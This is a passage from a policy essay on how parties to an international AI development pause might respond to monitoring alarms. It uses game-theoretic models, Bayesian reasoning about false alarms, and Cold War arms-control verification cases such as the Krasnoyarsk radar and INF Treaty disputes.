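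If every routine review instead had a detection rate of 7/8, waiting for two alarms in a row would deter a breakout as long as two reviews fitted into the window. Two reviews would lead to a response 77% of the time, far above the 32% needed. With quarterly reviews, deterrence would last until about month 23. But at Gan's baseline price, reviews that good would cost about twelve times what cooperation is worth. A party on a limited budget could more easily be lenient if it combined cheap routine monitoring with a fast, thorough inspection after a first alarm.

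### Adding false alarms to the model

These dates reflect only the downside of leniency, because Gan assumes that every finding is true. Under that assumption, a party learns nothing new from a second alarm. If some alarms are false, a strict rule might have a later last date but still end most pauses long before that date.

A rough calculation can include both effects. Suppose that A watches B, that each review has a false alarm rate of 1/8, and that the pause also ends at the last date from the table above, at the baseline monitoring cost. If B complies throughout, the pause lasts this long on average:

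| Reviews | A responds to the first alarm | A responds to two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 7.4 months | 12.6 months |
| Quarterly | 13.6 months | 4 months |

With monthly reviews, leniency adds about five months because it prevents many false endings and takes little time. With quarterly reviews, waiting for a second alarm does more harm than the false alarms would. Leniency's advantage under monthly reviews also depends on their false alarm rate. At a rate of 1/24, the two rules would do about equally well, at a little over 13 months each.

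The calculation favors the strict rule because it leaves out the damage that frequent false alarms do to deterrence, as in the quarterly example. Gan lists false findings and private monitoring among the things that could make cooperation harder. The game also covers only one round of decisions. In it, a country cannot send inspectors, impose a smaller penalty or return to the pause after a mistake, and the prospect of renewing the agreement cannot encourage it to comply.

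### Rivals that are closer together

In Gan's main example, a follower depends on a clear leader. The more the follower can do by itself, the less time the leader can wait before answering an alarm. The last column below again approximates the two-alarm rule with monthly reviews, at the baseline monitoring cost.

| The two rivals | Window at the start | Last date, first alarm | Last date, two in a row |
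|---|---|---|---|
| Follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 | About month 14 |
| Follower gets 61% from the leader | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 | About month 3 |
| Follower gets 41% from the leader | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 | Never |
| Follower has equal computing power but is six months behind | 4.4 months | Never | Never |
| Equals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | Month 12.4 | About month 9 |
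| Equals, where a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | Never | Never |

Cheaper monitoring helps most here. If monitoring cost half as much, a leader facing a follower with equal computing power would need a window of 3.45 months and have 4.4, so a pause could start. But waiting for a second monthly review would use up the spare time, which is less than a month.

The model is about governments, but the table is also relevant to US companies, which Amodei described as rarely more than a few months apart. They would have little time to wait for a second alarm unless a lead had to be much longer than usual to be decisive. However, evaluators inside each company could probably check a first alarm within days, which gives companies an advantage over governments.

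Unequal stakes also make the last date earlier. If the leader expected 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from a breakout. The last date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader expected 60%, it would be month 2.9.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan presents the numbers as an illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The numbers also apply to a pause that begins when AI can fully automate machine learning engineering. A pause that began earlier or later could have a very different window.

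Some of the physical inputs have more support. Gan took the six-month lead from a range of four to eight months proposed by the AI Futures Project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. For the growth of computing power, Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), cites the finding that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The model uses the growth of a country's total stock of chips, which is a different quantity. The difference matters because with a doubling time of three months, the last date would be month 10.9. The speed of AI progress at full effort matters much less. If going from automated engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts took 36 months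 instead of 18, the last date would be month 19.1.

The parties can also change some of the inputs. If the agreement required both countries to do the same amount of safety research and verified that they did, cooperation would become safer and a breakout less tempting. In Gan's example, this would move the last date to month 25.5. Waiting 1.3 months for a second alarm would bring it back to about month 19, so the research requirement could offset the delay from leniency if reviews are monthly. Better security would also help. If the leader halved the rate at which its knowledge reaches the follower, the initial catch-up time would rise from 12 to 14.9 months.

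A high assumed risk of catastrophe can make deterrence fail. In Gan's simulation of AI development, the chance of catastrophe is 80% with a race and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. If these figures replace the milder ones in the game, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breakout by racing. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the leader's threat to race credible, and the pause is then worth keeping from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% for a single country, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little that it fails almost immediately. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause lasts until month 5.3.

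### When is it too late to answer?

Gan's window closes when the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in the same simulation, a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months while the follower advances can still be the first to build AI that surpasses top experts, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace.

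So if all that matters is who arrives first, the follower's breakout is not decisive and the leader can wait a long time before responding. The 12-month window matters if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower could use it for a cyberattack that stops the leader from recovering. The follower cannot wait as long when the leader breaks out, because the leader starts ahead and does faster research. Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond. If this window also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of progress at full speed is decisive, the follower's last date to respond falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4. A rule that makes both sides wait equally long may therefore put the follower at greater risk.

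*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the opposite extreme, in which a breakout is irreversible. A state that suffers a nuclear first strike may still be able to retaliate, and the worse the retaliation would be, the more an attacker must expect to gain before it strikes. In the paper's model of a race to AI with human-level general abilities, the loser has no credible second strike, so making the disaster worse does not raise the threshold for acting first. If that is right, a party gains nothing by threatening to respond once it is too late to stop a breakout.

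Aarne and Petrie avoid a sharp cut-off by asking how likely the first party to defect is to win the race that follows. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing at 0. If winning is worth U and an uncontrolled race has a chance p of catastrophe, neither side gains by defecting as long as

chance that the first defector wins < 1 / (U × (1 − p))

With U = 1.5 and p = 10%, the limit is 74%. Aarne and Petrie expect fast detection to keep the defector's actual chance of winning near 50%. If each month without a response added four percentage points to that chance, the other side would have six months to respond. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit would fall to 56% and the time to about six weeks. How long a party can safely wait therefore depends heavily on how much its rival values winning, which monitoring a data centre would not reveal.

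Aarne and Petrie also think the two sides could recover from a small violation if it had not given the defector too large an advantage. The defector could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. A quick response also helps recovery by limiting the advantage that the two sides have to undo.

### Hidden progress and the danger of racing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the problem for two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means developing only as fast as safety allows.

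Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up during the lag builds a lead, and it keeps that lead because both firms then race at the same speed. For example, if the safe pace is half of full speed and progress stays hidden for six months, the cheating firm gains a three-month lead. A rival that waited for a second sign before responding would in effect lengthen the lag.

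How much lag the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. When the risk is low, they race even if the lag is very short. When it is high enough, they keep to the safe pace however long the lag, because racing would endanger the cheat's own profits too much. In between, they keep to the safe pace only if the lag is below some maximum. If the risk is constant and profits and safety have the values used in one of the paper's examples, raising the risk of disaster from 0.7 to 0.9 per unit of time roughly triples that maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag.

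This seems to conflict with Gan's finding that a very dangerous race can make a pause harder to keep. But Gan's pause depends on a threat to race, which a country may be unwilling to carry out if racing would probably destroy it. The firms need no such threat when the risk is high, because each wants to keep the safe pace whatever its rival does. A party that believes its rival sees the danger this way can wait longer before answering a doubtful alarm, but it has to be right about what the rival believes.

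*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also examines when self-interest could lead two states to pause, and measures the leading state's advantage. The states in its model choose only between racing and pausing, so the model is more relevant to whether to enter a pause than to how to answer an alarm.

### Responses other than racing

In all these models, a party answers a breach by developing AI itself, but a state could also sabotage its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this rather than let a rival gain a large advantage, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Gan's game leaves this option out. Sabotage could lengthen the response window, because a state too far behind to catch up might still be able to disable the leading project.

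Planning to respond with sabotage would also make a false alarm much more dangerous, because attacking an innocent rival's data centres could start a war, while restarting training by mistake would damage the pause. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss deterrence as a promising alternative to racing but warn of military escalation. They add that better surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, leaving only more open attacks. If sabotage is the planned response, the extra time is best spent checking the alarm.

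Even a restart may be hard to undo. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that would each rather stop developing a dangerous technology if the other stops too. Each learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During that delay, the first to stop falls behind and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, both may keep developing the technology until disaster strikes.

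Two countries that abandoned a pause over a false alarm would face much the same problem when they tried to return to it. Detecting sooner that the other side has stopped would not always help. If each side has some doubt about whether the other would ever stop, faster detection means that each loses less by waiting for the other to go first, and this can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have been possible. Detection has to become faster still before an early stop is possible again.

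## What would a response rule that uses both look like?

Because a pause is hard to restore, A should be fairly confident before it restarts development. But if it waits for the next quarterly review, a guilty rival gains three more months. A quick check by a different method could give A more confidence with less delay.

### How much a second alarm adds

In the earlier example, one alarm raised A's suspicion of B from 5% to 27%. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and an alarm is seven times as likely if B is cheating (7/8) as if it is not (1/8). Each independent alarm therefore multiplies the odds by seven:

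| Evidence | Odds that B is cheating | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One alarm | 7 to 19 | 27% |
| Two independent alarms | 49 to 19 | 72% |
| Three independent alarms | 343 to 19 | 95% |
| One alarm, then a quiet independent check | 1 to 19 | 5% |

The second alarm adds this much only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If A's analysts mistake a surge in customer use for a training run and measure the data centre's power again a week later, the surge will probably still be there and they will make the same mistake. The next table assumes that the second look sometimes just repeats the first result and is otherwise independent:

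| Chance that the second look repeats the first result | Probability of a breach after two alarms | Share of innocent suspects that the second look clears |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 88% |
| 50% | 38% | 44% |
| 80% | 30% | 18% |
| 100% | 27% | 0% |

Using a poor method with different weaknesses can be more useful than repeating a good one. If the second method had a false alarm rate of 25% and a detection rate of only 50%, an alarm from it would raise the probability from 27% to 42%.

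Two different instruments are not necessarily independent. A customer surge would make both a satellite's thermal image and a power meter reading misleading, but an inspector who looked at which jobs were running would not be misled. A party could use one of the three approaches that Shih and colleagues describe to check an alarm from another.

### Four steps after an alarm

A graduated rule would start with responses that do little harm if B is innocent, and move to harsher ones only as the evidence gets stronger.

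| Step | Cost if the alarm is false | Effect if the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A asks B for an explanation within a week | Some staff time and irritation | B learns that A has noticed something and can start hiding it |
| 2. A inspects by another method within three more weeks | B may expose secrets | B gains up to a month of training, but A will probably confirm the breach |
| 3. A restarts part of its work, in a way it can reverse | Some added danger, and B may do the same | A limits B's lead while leaving a way back |
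| 4. A withdraws from the pause | Both lose a pause that both were keeping | A can respond fully, but the race resumes |

For the third step, A might train a model up to an agreed size and leave it sealed with a third party, which would delete it if later evidence cleared B. A's researchers would still remember what they learned from training it, so A could not reverse this step completely.

B might also refuse the inspection. An innocent party may do so to protect its secrets, so a refusal does not prove guilt. If a guilty B would refuse 60% of the time and an innocent one 15%, a refusal would raise the probability of a breach from 27% to 60%. That might justify a partial restart but probably not a full withdrawal.

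Suppose the inspection is as accurate as the quarterly review and independent of it, and A takes the third step only if both indicate a breach. The rule then compares with the simpler ones as follows:

| Rule | Chance of a restart against an innocent rival within two years | Average time to respond to a continuous breach |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after the first alarm | 66% | 3.4 months |
| Restart after two quarterly alarms in a row | 10% | 7.3 months |
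| Inspect after the first alarm, then restart in part | 12% | 4.9 months |

The graduated rule protects an innocent rival almost as well as waiting for two quarterly alarms, and saves more than two months. If A withdrew fully only after a third independent check, the chance of withdrawing from an innocent rival within two years would be under 2%.

It also deters one-quarter breaches, which the two-alarm rule deters poorly. The chance of a restart is 77% if B breaches and 1.6% if it complies. The 75-point gap is the same as under the first-alarm rule, but A punishes an innocent B only an eighth as often. Because each alarm leads to an inspection, B gains nothing by alternating between breaching and complying.

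This works only if inspectors can find traces of a breach that has already stopped and have a good detection rate. If the review and the inspection each detected only half of breaches, A would restart after only a quarter of them. A mild third step also deters only breaches that gain B little. With δ at 0.95, as before, a partial restart that lowered B's payoff by 1 point would deter breaches worth up to about 0.7 points to B. A would have to keep the restart going for longer to deter a breach worth more.

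### What an explanation is worth

B will probably deny the breach whether or not it is guilty. The Nottingham experiment, in which players could blame the computer for their defections, gives some idea of how far to trust a denial. Arechar and colleagues found that the messages were true 78% of the time when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2, and 68% of the time when it was 1.5. Nearly all the lies came from players who defected and claimed they had meant to cooperate.

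Messages raised cooperation only at the higher ratio. At the lower ratio, they may have discouraged players from trying to cooperate. With messages, 28% of players meant to cooperate in the first round, compared with 39% without them, though the difference was only marginally significant.

Many players adopted a graduated rule on their own. They punished an admitted defection at once but punished claimed accidents only after the second one. An estimated 30% of players did this at b/c = 2, and 18% at b/c = 1.5.

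When there was little to gain from cooperation (b/c = 1.5), players who usually opened by defecting and falsely claiming an accident earned 0.43 points a round, against 0.24 for everyone else. At b/c = 2, players who usually opened with honest cooperation did better, earning 0.95 against 0.85 for the others. But even then, in simulations against the estimated mix of players, someone who always defected and always blamed the computer would have earned 1.09 points a round, barely less than the 1.14 earned by the best cooperative rules. Someone who always defected and admitted it would have earned 0.68.

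Players who had meant to cooperate almost always said so, while those who deliberately defected for the first time in a game claimed it was an accident about half the time. If B's denials were equally informative, a denial would lower the probability of a breach from 27% to about 17%. But a guilty government would almost certainly deny the breach, so its denial should leave the probability near 27%. A should therefore ask for an explanation with evidence it can check, such as a fault report or the customer records for the days in question, and use that explanation to decide where to inspect.

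### How the superpowers handled disputed evidence

The United States and the Soviet Union had a formal version of the first step. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences, and a companion agreement limited missile launchers. The treaty also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could bring it not only suspected violations but also "situations which may be considered ambiguous". A State Department paper printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) lists the disputes, including these:

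| What one side saw | The other side's explanation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar new silos at Soviet missile sites (1973) | They were for launch control, not missiles | Further intelligence agreed, and the United States closed the matter in 1977 |
| A Soviet air defence radar that seemed to track ballistic missiles (1973–74) | It had not taken part in any forbidden test | The activity stopped soon after the United States raised it |
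| 41 old Soviet launchers still not fully dismantled after the deadline (1976) | The Soviets admitted the delay before the United States raised it | The Soviets agreed to start no sea trials of replacement submarines until they finished, and kept to this |
| Large shelters over American missile silos (from 1973) | They kept out the weather | The United States nearly halved their size in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |

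The silos were a false alarm that a strict rule might have treated as a violation. The radar activity stopped without anyone having to admit anything. The limit on sea trials is a useful model for the third step because the party at fault temporarily gave something up, so the other side did not need to build anything. The United States made its own innocent conduct easier to recognise by changing its shelters.

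Some alarms never reached the Commission. In 1975 American officials investigated signs that the Soviets had blinded US satellites with something like a laser, and concluded that the cause was several large fires along broken gas pipelines.

Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, told the senators that privacy helped because the two sides could clear up a doubtful case before outsiders concluded that the agreements were falling apart. He also wanted governments to raise concerns promptly, since delay increases suspicion and might encourage the other side to go further. The forum still depended on politics. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the Commission had a much smaller role during Ronald Reagan's first term, when public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder.

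### Detecting the violations that matter

The superpowers did not expect to detect every violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that in the 1970s, US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also detect smaller violations that might call for a political response. But officials defended treaties in much the same terms under both standards.

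For an AI pause, the parties would have to agree on the smallest secret advance that could matter, then design monitoring to detect it early enough for the other side to respond. They would still question smaller breaches but would not have to end the pause over them.

A radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk tested this approach. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one was far inland. An American satellite first detected it in July 1983, after several years of construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The Soviets said it tracked objects in space. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) reports that three members of Congress visited the site in 1987 and doubted that explanation, though they largely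 agreed that the radar was unsuited to directing missile defences. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it.

Patience worked, but it took six years. The United States could afford to wait because the radar added little to Soviet defences, and the Soviets had a reason to give way because they wanted further arms treaties. Few AI pauses could survive a six-year dispute over a training run. The Soviets could also undo the violation by taking the radar down, but a party that had secretly trained a model could not fully undo the training.

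Some critics thought the United States had been too patient. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and that it was a mistake to dismiss them or to rely on the Commission. A later case gives this view some support. In 2007 Russia tested a missile with multiple warheads that was essentially an existing single-warhead type. The START treaty would normally have forbidden this. Podvig and Woolf note that the missile let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. The United States apparently chose not to object, and the two sides agreed that a red box on the missile's container would distinguish it from the older type. A rule about significant violations therefore works only if the government is willing to apply it.

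### When consultation failed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States told Russia in 2013 that it suspected a breach and made the accusation public in 2014, but the treaty's consultation body did not formally meet on the matter until late 2016. The United States did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, and publicly explained the alleged violation a year later. Russia denied the accusation, and the treaty ended in August 2019. By then Russia had deployed several battalions with the missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

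By all indications, Podvig and Woolf write, the United States had convincing evidence, but it never showed that evidence to Russia or the public. Unlike in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the two sides therefore never agreed on the basic facts. They could not settle the matter by inspection either, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 and were designed to check the removal of old missiles, not the range of new ones. It is also doubtful that either government still wanted the treaty enough to save it.

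The graduated rule could avoid some of these problems. A would have to state which site and activity it suspected, and the right to inspect would last as long as the pause. Fixed deadlines for the explanation and the inspection would stop a guilty party from using talks to gain time. But no procedure can keep a pause going if one side wants to leave.

### When to be stricter or more lenient

How soon A should take a costly step depends on two quantities. Let F be the cost of taking it against an innocent rival, and H the extra harm from waiting if the rival is guilty. If p is the probability of a breach, A should act at once when

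pH > (1 − p)F

With the 5% starting suspicion, one alarm justifies acting if H is more than 2.7 times F. After two independent alarms, H only has to exceed about 0.4 times F.

Suppose an alarm concerns a data centre that could train a decisive model in two months, and an inspection would take six weeks. H is very large in this case, so A should begin a partial restart while the inspection goes ahead. If the alarm concerns a few hundred chips and another independent check is due next week, H is small and A loses little by waiting. A can also reduce H by using the inspection period to prepare for a restart, for example by assembling staff and reserving chips.

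A's initial suspicion matters just as much. If A thought B only 1% likely to be cheating, H would have to be 14 times F to justify acting on one alarm, but at 20% it would only have to be 0.6 times F. A long clean record is therefore a reason for leniency, but the response window may shrink during a pause, as it does in Gan's model, and a shorter window raises H.

This comparison covers only the current alarm and takes B's conduct as given. Excusing every alarm that was probably false would weaken deterrence, as in the cartel model. The parties should therefore decide before the pause starts which step to take for each kind of alarm.

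### Do published tolerances help cheaters?

If the rule is public, B can work out how much it can do without setting off a serious response. Graybeal warned in 1979 that if a treaty gave exact numbers for what counted as a forbidden test, the other side could design around them. He also thought Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

Yet vague limits can be exploited too. In 1972 the United States wanted to stop the Soviets from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the two sides could not agree on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of the talks, the United States announced its own definition, which the Soviets had not accepted. The Soviets then deployed a missile that was large enough to worry the Americans but did not violate the agreement. Graybeal himself thought it essential that a treaty clearly define what it limits.

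The parties could therefore publish what the pause forbids and how they will respond to each kind of finding, but keep secret how sensitive their instruments are. B would know that an alarm leads to an inspection, but not how large a training run would set one off. Keeping the responses secret would be dangerous, because B might mistake A's partial restart for a breach and breach the pause in return.

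A tolerance also doesn't have to make any activity completely safe for B. Under the graduated rule, a small breach can still lead to questions and an inspection without ending the pause. A could also inspect after one in ten quiet reviews, chosen at random. If B trained in secret every quarter without ever raising an alarm, inspectors with a detection rate of 7/8 would still have a 52% chance of catching it within two years. They would also have about a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a breach if B were innocent, so A would need a second look before acting on such a report.

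Finally, the parties can set the tolerance so low that a rival who used all of it would gain little. They would have to lower it over time as training methods improve.
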